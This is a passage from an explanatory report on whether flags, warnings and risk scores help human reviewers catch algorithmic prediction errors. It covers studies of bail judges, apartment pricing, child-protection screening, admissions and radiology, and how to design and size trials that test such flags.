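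Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that affect the outcome. An admitted patient may be more likely to get urgent treatment simply because they are in the hospital, which would make the doctors look more perceptive than they were. This is less of a concern at these hospitals, where a specialist usually decides on the treatment rather than the emergency doctor. Even a clear result would show only that the doctors have useful knowledge about some patients. It would not identify those patients, so nobody could build a flagging rule from it.

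#### Using that knowledge well

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied what happens when people act on such knowledge, or on what they believe is such knowledge. They examined bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges often override the recommendation. The legal aim is to release most people while avoiding misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

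A judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct regardless of skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. They also couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others, so the researchers used that variation to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

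On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. Ninety percent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the remaining 10% did better.

Skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court can't identify its skilled judges by counting overrides. The two groups were also similar in age, politics and years of experience, though far fewer of the skilled judges had worked in law enforcement. The groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less skilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher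 toward low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

None of these judges saw flags, so the study does not show how they would respond to one. If a flag only led every judge to override more often, and the extra overrides resembled the existing ones, it would make decisions worse for nine judges out of ten but could improve them for the tenth. An average effect from a trial would hide that difference, which is a good reason to report results for individual reviewers.

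Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people average their own estimate with the algorithm's and give the algorithm about the same weight every time, whether or not they know something special about the case. This habit could lead even well-informed people to make bad overrides.

Suppose a manager forecasting sales always gives the algorithm 70% of the weight. For one product, the algorithm predicts 100 units, but the manager knows about a promotion and correctly predicts 200. The weighted average is 130, which is far too low. For another product, the algorithm correctly predicts 100, and the manager, with no extra information, guesses 60. The weighted average is 88, which is worse than the algorithm's prediction alone. A flag that lowered the algorithm's weight to 50% for both products would change the forecasts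 to 150 and 80, making the first more accurate and the second less accurate.

In an online experiment with demand forecasts for 20 products, this habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which facts the algorithm used cut the error by 25%. In a third, encouraging participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only based on their private information cut it by 34%. These results suggest that reviewers benefit more from learning what information the model lacks than from a general reason to trust it less.

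In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) attribute people's underuse of confident AI predictions more to overrating their own information than to underrating the AI. A reviewer who overrates their own information would have a high h before any flag appeared, and a warning might raise it further.

#### Noticing which predictions are bad

Even a reviewer with good judgment must apply it to the right cases. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked participants, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked on a national math test. For each student, participants saw nine facts and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. One group of 184 could adjust the recommendation before submitting it.

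Participants adjusted 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving them. But they adjusted 64% of the recommendations with smaller errors and only 60% of those with the largest errors (at least 26 percentile points). When they made an adjustment, they moved the better recommendations by 11.3 points on average and the worst ones by 9.6. Their final answers were off by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 in a group that had to accept the recommendations unchanged.

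The differences are small, and the task was hard for participants, who had the same nine facts as the model, little knowledge of American schools, and no feedback. Many of the largest errors probably involved students who did much better or worse than anyone could have guessed from their profiles. A flag would have directed attention to those students but given participants no way to improve the predictions. The experiment does show that people who choose for themselves which cases to examine may not look hardest where the errors are, so a flagging rule could improve on their choices.

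### Testing a flag against a random one

A trial that only compares flags with no flags can't separate two possible benefits. Reviewers may do better because the rule picked out the right cases, or because any request to look again makes them more careful. Adding a third group that sees random flags can help distinguish these effects.

Suppose researchers collect closed cases with known outcomes, some predicted correctly and some incorrectly. One group of reviewers sees the cases without flags. A second group sees flags on the cases the rule selects. A third group sees the same number of flags, with the same wording, on randomly selected cases. The researchers make a new random selection for each reviewer, so each case is flagged for some reviewers in this group but not others.

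The random flags show the effect of the message by itself. The request to look again makes people more discerning if it raises the correction rate much more than the mistaken override rate, but it only makes them change more answers if it raises both rates equally. The test therefore needs right predictions as well as wrong ones, and the apartment experiment had no right ones.

Comparing the real flags with random ones shows how much the rule's choice of cases improves decisions. If 10% of 1,000 predictions are wrong and the rule flags 100 cases with 30% precision, 30 flags fall on wrong predictions. Random flagging would put only about ten there. If r and h change as in the earlier example, the real flags lead to 2.5 more right decisions and the random flags to 2.5 fewer. Choosing cases by the rule rather than at random therefore adds five right decisions, but a trial without the random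 group would show a gain of only 2.5.

The rule may instead flag errors that reviewers cannot fix. If the correction rate on those cases rose by only five points instead of 20, the real flags would lose two decisions per 100, hardly better than the lottery. Flag precision would still be three times as high, so anyone who judged the rule by precision alone would think it had succeeded.

Reviewers see the same screen whether the flag on a case is real or random. If they respond differently, it must be because of what they have learned about flags from other cases, such as whether flags are usually informative. Each reviewer in a trial should therefore see only real flags or only random ones. A reviewer who saw both would learn from the random flags to ignore the real ones, and the trial would understate how much the flagging rule can help.

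Random flags would be hard to justify in a working emergency department because they would draw doctors away from patients who need them. Researchers can avoid this problem by using closed cases. If they choose cases whose outcomes became known regardless of the original decision, they also avoid some of the missing outcomes that made the bail study so difficult.

### How many decisions the test needs

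To compare two rates, p₀ and p₁, the usual approximation for the number of decisions per group is

n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The constant gives the trial 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise in the correction rate from 0.40 to 0.60, the formula gives about 94 decisions on wrong predictions per group. For a rise in the mistaken override rate from 0.05 to 0.10, it gives about 431 decisions on right predictions per group. Because the smaller change needs far more data, a modest trial can detect the increase in corrections but miss the increase in mistaken overrides. Three groups need about 1,575 decisions in total.

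Even that would not show whether the flag helps overall. With 30% precision, the estimated gain of 2.5 points would have a 95% margin of error of nearly five points. To detect the gain itself with the same power, each group would need about 3,000 decisions on flagged cases.

Good models make few wrong predictions. If 5% are wrong, researchers would need about 1,880 cases to find 94 errors. They could instead assemble a set in which errors are more common, measure r and h on it, and then use the true value of e in the gain formula. But this works only if the extra errors don't change r and h, and Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that they may. In one of their models of behavior, decision makers who can see when the algorithm was wrong follow it less as its errors add up. Withholding outcomes from reviewers until the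 trial ends would reduce this problem, though reviewers may notice some errors on their own.

The formula also treats every decision as independent, and one person's decisions are not. Some reviewers overturn a great deal and others almost nothing. If each reviewer makes m decisions, and two decisions by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

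Suppose each reviewer handles 25 right predictions and ρ is 0.05. The factor is then 2.2, which raises the 431 decisions to about 948 and requires 38 reviewers per group. A trial with three doctors and thousands of cases per doctor would meet the first target many times over but reveal little about doctors in general. Likewise, a few judges drawn at random from the bail study would probably include none of the skilled ones.

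### Reviewers who change during the trial

It would be cheaper to show each reviewer flags on some cases and not others, using a coin toss to decide for each case. Each reviewer's decisions with flags could then be compared with their own decisions without them. This works only if a flag on one case doesn't affect how the reviewer treats the next.

Raji and Liu question that assumption for algorithmic advice of any kind. They discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a single judge saw a risk score in even-numbered cases and none in odd-numbered ones. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who has the score only half the time may settle on ignoring it.

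In the simplest version of their model, a judge follows the score only if it has appeared in more than a fixed share of past cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the judge the score in alternate cases would show no effect, even though the judge would follow the score every time if the court showed it in every case. In another version, the judge has a limited capacity to act on high-risk predictions and responds less as they become more frequent. A reviewer could respond to flags the same way, so a trial that showed half of them might make them look more effective than they would be in full use.

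Their paper suggests randomizing at two levels, a design researchers already use to study job markets and other settings where people affect one another. In a study of flags, each reviewer would form a cluster. The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to see flags on all, half or none of their eligible cases, then randomly choose which cases to flag for the reviewers assigned half. If a flag works equally well in the half and full groups, reviewers are probably treating each case separately. If it doesn't, an organization planning to flag every eligible case needs the results from the full group.

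Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how people's behavior changes as they get used to the assistance. They define four effects, which the table restates for flags.

| Effect at a given time | Reviewers who... | compared with reviewers who... |
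|---|---|---|
| Global | have always had flags | have never had flags |
| Immediate | get flags for the first time | have never had flags |
| Habituation | have always had flags | get flags for the first time |
| Skilling | have just lost their flags | have never had flags |

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after eight weeks the reviewers who have never had flags are right in 80% of eligible cases. Those who get flags for the first time that week are right in 84%, those who have had them throughout in 81%, and those who have just lost them in 77%. The immediate effect is +4 points and the habituation effect is −3, for a global effect of +1. The skilling effect is −3, so the reviewers who lost their flags have become worse at finding errors without help. An organization that kept the flags would gain only one of the four points that a one-day experiment would measure.

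Wang and Baiocchi also show that using a coin toss in each case to decide whether to show a recommendation can give a biased estimate of its effect. In one of their models, seeing a recommendation raises the chance that a person agrees with it by a fixed amount, plus a further amount that depends on how often the person has seen recommendations before. Suppose the fixed amount is 10 percentage points and the further amount is 20 points for someone who has seen a recommendation in every past case. If the trial shows recommendations half the time, past exposure stays near one half and the measured effect is about 10 + 10 = 20 points. If recommendations were shown in every case, the effect would approach 30 points. Collecting more cases would not close this gap, because no one in the trial has full exposure.

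Their remedy is a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people have the assistance throughout, some never have it, some start at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. At each point the researchers can compare people who have just started using the assistance, people who have used it for longer and people who have just lost it. Their example has 20 decision makers over five periods.

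The drawback is that fewer people contribute to the estimate of the global effect. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that where decision makers are few, researchers may prefer to assign each one to assistance throughout or to none. Researchers running a flag trial would have particular reason to do this, because random flags would need their own staggered groups. They could more simply keep each reviewer on real flags, random flags or no flags throughout, and report r and h separately for early and late cases. This would show whether the gain lasts, but not how reviewers perform after the flags are removed.

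## Messages that point out what is unusual

A message about an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms helps only if reviewers would otherwise miss the combination, or notice it but fail to act on it. The message's value therefore depends on how well people handle unusual cases without one.

### Noticing unusual cases without a message

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) studied this in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, using three sets of cases. In two, participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. In the third, they read short biographies and named each person's profession. A model offered a prediction for every case. The researchers made some cases unfamiliar to the model by keeping a whole type out of its training data. For example, a model might learn only from older defendants and then make predictions about younger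 ones.

People agreed with the model less often on defendants whose cases were unfamiliar to the model, and they accepted fewer of its wrong predictions. They agreed with it more often on unfamiliar biographies. On familiar cases of all three kinds, people with the model's help tended to do worse than the model alone. On unfamiliar defendants, they occasionally did slightly better than the model.

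These results don't show that anyone noticed which cases were unusual. A participant who believes that young defendants usually reoffend will reject some of the model's wrong predictions about them without suspecting that the model's training data included no young defendants. People may also have become more willing to reject any prediction about an unfamiliar defendant, right or wrong, which would raise both the correction rate and the mistaken override rate.

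Liu and colleagues also gave some participants an interactive display that let them change the details of a case and see how the prediction changed. In the defendant tasks, these participants found the model's help more useful but were no more accurate. They were more likely to fixate on features such as age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

Evidence from professionals is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined decisions by staff who screen calls to a child welfare hotline. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), the screeners followed the algorithm's recommendation less often when the displayed score misestimated the child's risk, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

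Unlike the hotline staff, the students in Zurich who predicted math rankings adjusted the worst recommendations slightly less often than the better ones. A likely reason is that hotline staff have a caller's account of what is happening to the child, which can directly contradict a score, while the students had only the same nine facts as the model. A message about an oddity probably adds little when a contradicting fact is already hard to miss. It is more useful when the oddity is on the screen but easy to overlook, as in the apartment experiments.

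### How a prediction hides an odd apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in all. They recruited people living in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50. They originally wanted to test whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. They added the message about unusual apartments only in the fourth experiment, to explain the results of the other three.

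The first experiment had 1,250 participants, and everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. One group had no model. The other four groups had a model that used either two of the facts or all eight, with its formula either visible or hidden. The researchers rounded the models' predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, chose apartments for which the rounded predictions matched. Participants practiced on ten apartments, learning the sale price of each, and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves.

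Ten of these apartments were ordinary. The other two were the real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000, and the invented one with three bathrooms. The researchers always showed these two last because people tend to lose trust in a model after seeing it make a mistake.

On the ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but they would have done better by always copying the model's price. On the two-bathroom apartment, the people without a model were the most accurate. People with a model lowered its inflated price, but not by enough. They evidently had some sense that the price was wrong, but seeing it kept their estimates too high.

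People who could see the formula did worse on the three-bathroom apartment, staying closer to the model's price than people who could not (p = 0.003). The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and found the same thing. It divided prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people.

The evidence is less consistent for the two-bathroom apartment. In both experiments, people who could see the formula made larger errors in pricing it, but their estimates were not significantly closer to or further from the model's price than other participants' estimates. These findings are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the sale price and the model's price must move away from one as it moves toward the other. The effect of a visible formula is therefore clearest for the more unusual of the two apartments.

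Participants' stated confidence in the model was a poor guide to how much they relied on it. In the first experiment, participants with the visible two-fact formula reported slightly more confidence in the predictions than participants with the hidden eight-fact one, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but their estimates followed the predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. An organization that only surveys its reviewers about their trust in a model could easily misjudge how much they rely on it.

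### Two explanations for the effect of the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloads people with information. A participant reading coefficients and following the arithmetic may not notice that the apartment has three bathrooms but only one bedroom.

They also suggest that anchoring, the pull of a number already in view, may have affected the results. In the first two experiments, each participant's guess about the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. People who could see the formula guessed the prediction well, so when the model overpriced an apartment, the guess on their screen was far too high. People who could not see the formula tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses were too low, which happened to pull their final estimates in the right direction.

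The third experiment changed what people had in front of them. A thousand new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before hearing that there was a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their own first estimate beside the model's price, and gave a final answer. The researchers measured how far people moved with a standard quantity called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

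Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a model price of $1,500,000 and ends at $1,150,000 has moved halfway to the model's price, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight people gave the model's price was about the same whether they saw the simple visible formula or the hidden one that used eight facts. Telling people that the hidden model's prices came from a human expert also made no difference.

This time, people who could see the formula corrected the model's prices for unusual apartments as well as those who could not. This may be because they had first looked at each apartment without the formula to distract them, or because they saw their own estimate beside the model's price. The experiment provides only weak evidence that estimating first helps, because everyone made a first estimate. It can only be compared with the earlier experiments, which also had different practice rounds and asked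 people to guess the model's prediction.

A pilot study showed a practical difficulty with asking for a first estimate. Participants estimated one apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, revised their estimate and went on to the next apartment. People who could see the model's two-fact formula soon gave first estimates closer to the prediction they had not yet seen. They had probably learned that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and started doing the same. Reviewers who work with the same model every day may also pick up its way of estimating, including its mistakes.

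### Adding the message

The fourth experiment tested the message on 800 new participants, all of whom had the two-fact model. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the formula or not, and to see the message or not, which made four groups of about 200. To remove one source of anchoring, they no longer asked participants to guess the model's price. Participants saw the price, rated their confidence that it was right, and then gave their own estimate.

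Participants saw five practice apartments and then five ordinary test apartments. Next, they saw an invented three-bathroom apartment and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, in random order, with an ordinary apartment between them. People in the message groups saw a red warning above each odd apartment and a request below it to take the layout into account.

On both odd apartments, people who saw the message gave estimates further below the model's price than people who did not (both p < 0.001). The published test statistics imply that the message lowered estimates by about a third of a standard deviation (95% interval roughly 0.2 to 0.5). If estimates were normally distributed, there would be about a 60% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the message gave a lower estimate than one who did not. Many people therefore either priced the apartment sensibly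 without the message or still priced it too high with it.

Without the message, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated prices, as before. Nobody had guessed the model's price this time, so anchoring on such a guess cannot fully explain the harm. With the message, seeing the formula made no significant difference for either apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the message neutralizes the harm.

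The test statistics support that conclusion better for the 726-square-foot apartment than for the 350-square-foot one. For the larger apartment, the effect of the formula fell from about 0.37 standard deviations without the message to almost exactly zero with it. For the smaller one, it fell from about 0.35 to 0.16. That remaining effect is not significantly different from zero, but it is also not significantly smaller than 0.35, so the message may have removed only part of the harm.

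If the spread of estimates was similar in all four groups, the same statistics give a rough idea of the message's effect on each kind of participant.

| Approximate effect of the message, in standard deviations | Formula visible | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Three bathrooms, 726 square feet | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Three bathrooms, 350 square feet | 0.45 | 0.26 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2, so for the 726-square-foot apartment, the effect on people who could not see the formula could be close to zero. Many systems in use show only a prediction or a score. The message may have less effect in those systems than the headline result suggests, because users see less information that could distract them.

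The results fit the overload explanation, though not perfectly. If people missed the third bathroom because they had too much information, the eight-fact formula should have made them miss it more often than the two-fact one. But in the first experiment, the number of facts made no clear difference to estimates for the three-bathroom apartment. People who saw the eight-fact formula did perform worst on ordinary apartments, but the researchers looked for that pattern only after seeing the data. Another possibility is that the formula persuades people. Someone who sees that three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to $1,050,000 may take that as a good reason for the price. A message that singles out the bathrooms would also weaken that reason.

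### Looking harder or moving away from the model

The message appeared only on apartments the model had badly overpriced, so the experiment could not measure mistaken overrides. People who read the message may have thought about what a third bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom home, or simply trusted the model less.

Lower estimates do not show that the message made people reason about the bathrooms, because distrust of the model alone could also lower them. People's own guesses for these apartments were already lower than the model's. In the first experiment, participants with no model gave lower prices for both odd apartments than participants who had one. Suppose a participant would guess $900,000 alone and sees a model price of $1,500,000. If she gives the model 60% of the weight, she answers $1,260,000. If the message lowers that weight to 40%, she answers $1,140,000.

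As with the sales forecasts in the previous section, the same shift in weight would make her answer worse if the model's price were right. The table compares three explanations of what the message does.

| What the message does | Odd apartment priced too high | Odd apartment priced correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people understand the case | Estimates fall | Estimates stay near the model's price |
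| Makes people rely less on the model | Estimates fall toward people's own guesses | Estimates move toward people's own guesses and usually get worse |
| Suggests that the price should be lower | Estimates fall | Estimates fall and get worse |

All three explanations predict the researchers' result. Their predictions differ only when the model's price is correct, which is one reason to include such cases in a random-flag trial.

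The ordinary apartment, shown between the two odd ones, is a partial check on whether a warning taught people to mark down whatever came next. It carried no message, but half of the people in the message groups had just seen a warning on the 726-square-foot apartment and the other half on the 350-square-foot one. If the warning had had that effect, these people would have given lower estimates for the ordinary apartment than people who had seen no warning. Their estimates would also have been worse, because the model had already priced the apartment $292,000 too low.

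The flagged apartments also had no true prices, and the researchers measured improvement by how far a participant's estimate was from the model's price. By that measure, a participant who lowered the price of the three-bathroom apartment to $300,000 would have improved greatly, even if a real buyer would have paid $800,000. The real two-bathroom apartment could have shown whether people overcorrected, but the researchers did not use it in the fourth experiment.

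The first two experiments also suggest that a rule that put the message on too many apartments could reduce accuracy. When people changed the model's price for ordinary apartments, they made it less accurate on average. A message that led them to make larger changes to those prices would probably have reduced accuracy further.

### A risk score in child protection

A field trial in Colorado suggests that software can get social workers to focus on better information without telling them what to decide. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a county agency whose teams decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Each team has about six people and usually meets the morning after a report comes in. The team hears the caller's allegation, looks up the family's history and agrees on whether to send an investigator. Teams send one for about 30% of reports.

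The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The estimated chance was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The score drew mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services, nearly all of which staff could look up themselves. It did not use the new allegation. Staff knew this, and their training included examples in which the score and the right decision differed. For instance, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation.

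The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. The researchers randomly chose which households' scores the team could see, and the same screen showed no scores for the rest. A child who came back to the agency's attention stayed in the same group. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

#### What happened to the children

To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. Their main result is that injury visits fell by 29%. The table gives this result and the other four outcomes in their index of harm, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The categories overlap because an injury can also be an emergency.

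| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without scores | Change with scores | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 21.0 | −6.0 | −10.7 to −1.3 |
| Emergency, urgent and trauma visits | 66.0 | −10 | −21 to +1 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 16.8 | −2.0 | −6.3 to +2.3 |
| Assault and self-harm | 2.0 | −0.7 | −1.6 to +0.2 |
| Visits that doctors coded as maltreatment | 1.3 | −0.1 | −1.0 to +0.7 |

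The fall in injuries could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The estimates for all five outcomes showed improvement, but only the interval for injuries excludes zero.

These figures come from the 3,431 children whom callers reported in the first year of the trial. The researchers had not planned to restrict the sample this way, but they had sensible reasons. Children reported later had only a few months of hospital records, and the agency began showing scores for everyone when the trial ended. In the first-year group, the combined harm index fell by 0.061 standard deviations (interval 0.002 to 0.120). Among all 4,681 children, it fell by 0.049, and the interval just includes zero. The trial gives reasonable evidence that the scores reduced harm, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

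#### How the decisions changed

When teams could see scores, they appear to have chosen different children to investigate at every level of risk. They did not investigate more often, or investigate more of the high-scoring children. Among the children they investigated, the share with an injury that the investigator discovered rose from 6.0% to 11.1% (95% interval for the increase, 1.0 to 9.2 points). The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than their counterparts in the group without scores, though the interval for that difference just reaches zero.

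The highest score, 20, came closest to working as a flag. Slightly more than 5% of children received it, and teams did not have to investigate them. Teams that could see the score investigated about the same share of these children as teams that could not. But among those not investigated, the children whose teams could see the score later suffered much less harm (0.44 standard deviations, p = 0.071). If that difference is real, the score led teams to examine these cases more carefully and pick out the children in danger, as a flag should. However, the estimate is based on few children and could easily be due to chance.

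Grimon and Mills examined teams' discussion notes for changes in attention. When the score was available, the share of notes that mentioned siblings, other children or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points from 59.2% (95% interval, −0.2 to 8.4). The share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose by 4.3 points from 65.1% (0.2 to 8.4). The researchers take this as a sign that staff spent less effort piecing together the family's history and more effort considering the current allegation in light of that history.

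The notes support this reading only weakly. The words about time include "history", "past" and "previous", which refer to the kind of information the score already summarizes. An increase in these words as a group could therefore mean that teams talked more about the past and no more about the new allegation. The researchers also chose the word groups to fit their theory, after two more open-ended searches of the text had found no clear pattern. When they registered the trial, they did not know they would have the notes.

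The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, which Grimon and Mills identified in three ways. The table shows changes in the harm index in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less harm.

| Sign of a complicated case | Share of children | Effect of scores on other children | Additional effect on these children | 95% interval for the additional effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes express uncertainty | 52% | +0.018 | −0.153 | −0.27 to −0.04 |
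| Discussion lasts 15 minutes or more | 27% | −0.017 | −0.106 | −0.23 to +0.02 |
| Relevant hospital visit in the previous 180 days | 16% | −0.005 | −0.362 | −0.65 to −0.07 |

For the other children, the scores made almost no difference. The recent hospital visit is the most reliable of the three signs because it happened before the team could see any score. The score might have affected the other two, a question mark in the notes and a long discussion, because they come afterward, although the researchers found no change in how often they occurred. Teams could not see hospital visits directly, so staff must have recognized the danger to these children from something else in the report or the family's history.

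#### What the trial implies for flags

Teams in the trial's score group saw a number for nearly every child, but no message told them that a case was unusual or what was unusual about it. The trial offers only indirect evidence that software can redirect attention, from word counts and from improvements that the score's own value does not explain. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that the display might have worked partly as a general reminder to consider the family's history, whatever number it showed. Teams in both groups opened the same screen and were supposed to record either the score or its absence, which makes a pure reminder effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

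The conditions were also far more favorable than in the apartment experiments. The staff were professionals who had helped design the tool, and they decided in groups. Like Meehl's sociologist, who knows about the broken leg, they had information that the algorithm lacked, in their case a fresh allegation, and the score left them free to concentrate on it. The online forecasters in the previous section also did better once they knew which facts the algorithm had used. A warning about bathrooms doesn't give the reviewer this advantage, because the model already uses the number of bathrooms.

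### Scores that hardly moved admissions decisions

By contrast, the experiment by Lee and colleagues varied the score itself. It took place at a highly selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle and covered 19,545 applications. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10, based on a model's estimate of the chance of admission. The university meant the score to help them divide their attention, for instance by reading strong applications earlier or catching ones they might otherwise pass over quickly. It did not use the score to admit or reject anyone automatically.

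The researchers built two models in the same way, one from one year of past decisions and the other from two. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers would see, so the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed were randomly assigned the higher or lower of their two scores.

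Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +1.1. The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the two scores. When the scores differed by three points or more, some estimates were clearly positive and others clearly negative, with no consistent pattern.

Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of 1.1 percentage points would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The experiment rules out the possibility that officers simply follow the score, but the seemingly narrow interval still includes an effect large enough to matter to a rejected applicant.

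The result is consistent with the Colorado trial, where the value of the score also had little influence over which cases staff acted on. Lee and colleagues compared one score with another, so officers had a score in every case. If having any score changed how officers read applications, it would have done so in both groups, and the comparison would not reveal it. Admissions also has no agreed correct answer, so the researchers could measure whether decisions changed but not whether they improved.

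Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effect but cannot distinguish between them with their data. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but regarded modest differences as unimportant. Officers who pay little attention to a score beside an application might also overlook a colored flag in the same place, but those who discount only small differences might still respond to a message that names something specific, such as a transcript with a missing year.

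## Warnings about the prediction, and predictions withheld

Unlike the message about bathrooms, a low-confidence warning doesn't show the reviewer where to look. A careful reviewer might recheck the whole case, but going back to a first impression is easier, and that helps only if the impression was better than the prediction.

An organization can help reviewers by describing in advance where the model tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such descriptions with 225 participants in tasks that involved spotting fake reviews and classifying satellite images and birds. The descriptions could raise accuracy, partly because people caught more of the AI's failures and partly because they relied on it more where it was accurate. A low-confidence warning alone doesn't describe where the model fails, so any benefit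 must come from alerting reviewers that the prediction is uncertain.

### How doctors responded to warnings

Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, showed several kinds of alert to four radiologists and four other physicians. The doctors thought aloud while they checked chest X-rays for pneumonia, with a model's answer and confidence beside each one. One alert marked unusually high confidence (97% to 99%), and another marked unusually low confidence (53% to 55%). A third marked X-rays unlike the training data, here ones that looked like children's. The last appeared when the heat map, which shows the parts of the image behind the model's answer, highlighted areas outside the lungs.

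All but one of the doctors wanted the high-confidence alert. The four who were not radiologists also wanted the low-confidence alert, while the radiologists were divided. Radensky and colleagues suggest that doctors from other fields rely more on the AI and so gain more from knowing when it is unreliable.

Three radiologists described the low-confidence alert as a sign that they could disregard the model. One participant said it made them "just kind of rely on my own skills". The alert about children's X-rays gave a specific reason for doubt, but four participants also responded by discounting the model's answer. Another doctor was irritated that the AI was "making an excuse for itself". The doctors often noticed the misplaced heat maps without any alert.

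Four doctors said the high-confidence alert helped them reconsider when they disagreed with the model, though two worried that it would push them toward the model's answer. That is a danger if the model is confident and wrong.

### A test too small to settle the matter

Radensky and colleagues then tested the two confidence alerts on 33 radiologists. Each radiologist read nine X-rays with alerts and nine without. Both sets included two predictions with very high confidence and two with very low confidence, and one prediction in each pair was wrong. The radiologists rated their suspicion of pneumonia on a seven-point scale before and after seeing the model's prediction. Both sets showed the confidence figure, so the alert added only that the figure was unusual.

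The alerts did not significantly change how far the radiologists moved toward the correct answer, whether the model was confident or unconfident, right or wrong. The radiologists also had no significant preference for the assistant with alerts.

The researchers offer several reasons. A confidence of 51% or 99% stands out even without an alert. The X-rays may have been easy, because the researchers kept only those on which five expert radiologists agreed. The alerts were also shorter than those in the interviews, and perhaps easier to overlook.

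The study could have detected only a large effect. In each of the four comparisons, each radiologist judged one X-ray with an alert and one without. The published test statistics imply that no more than about eight of the 33 radiologists shifted their judgments by different amounts on the two X-rays. After correction for four comparisons, the test can't reach significance unless seven or eight radiologists differ, all in the same direction. The study would almost certainly have missed the effect of an alert that changed the mind of one radiologist in ten.

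The radiologists also made few mistakes for alerts to correct. On average, their first answers were right for seven of the eight X-rays with unusual confidence. That leaves about 33 mistaken answers in the whole study, half of them in the set without alerts. The result is some evidence that alerts don't help dramatically on easy X-rays when the confidence is already visible. We can learn very little from it about hard cases, or about systems that show no confidence figure.

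### Hiding the prediction

A reviewer who sees a warning still sees the prediction and can be swayed by it. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), people doing a conservation task judged images that the model had classified incorrectly. Those who saw only the model's prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with an average of 50.6% in the other conditions. Chance was 50%, so people in the other conditions were misled less but did only about as well as guessing.

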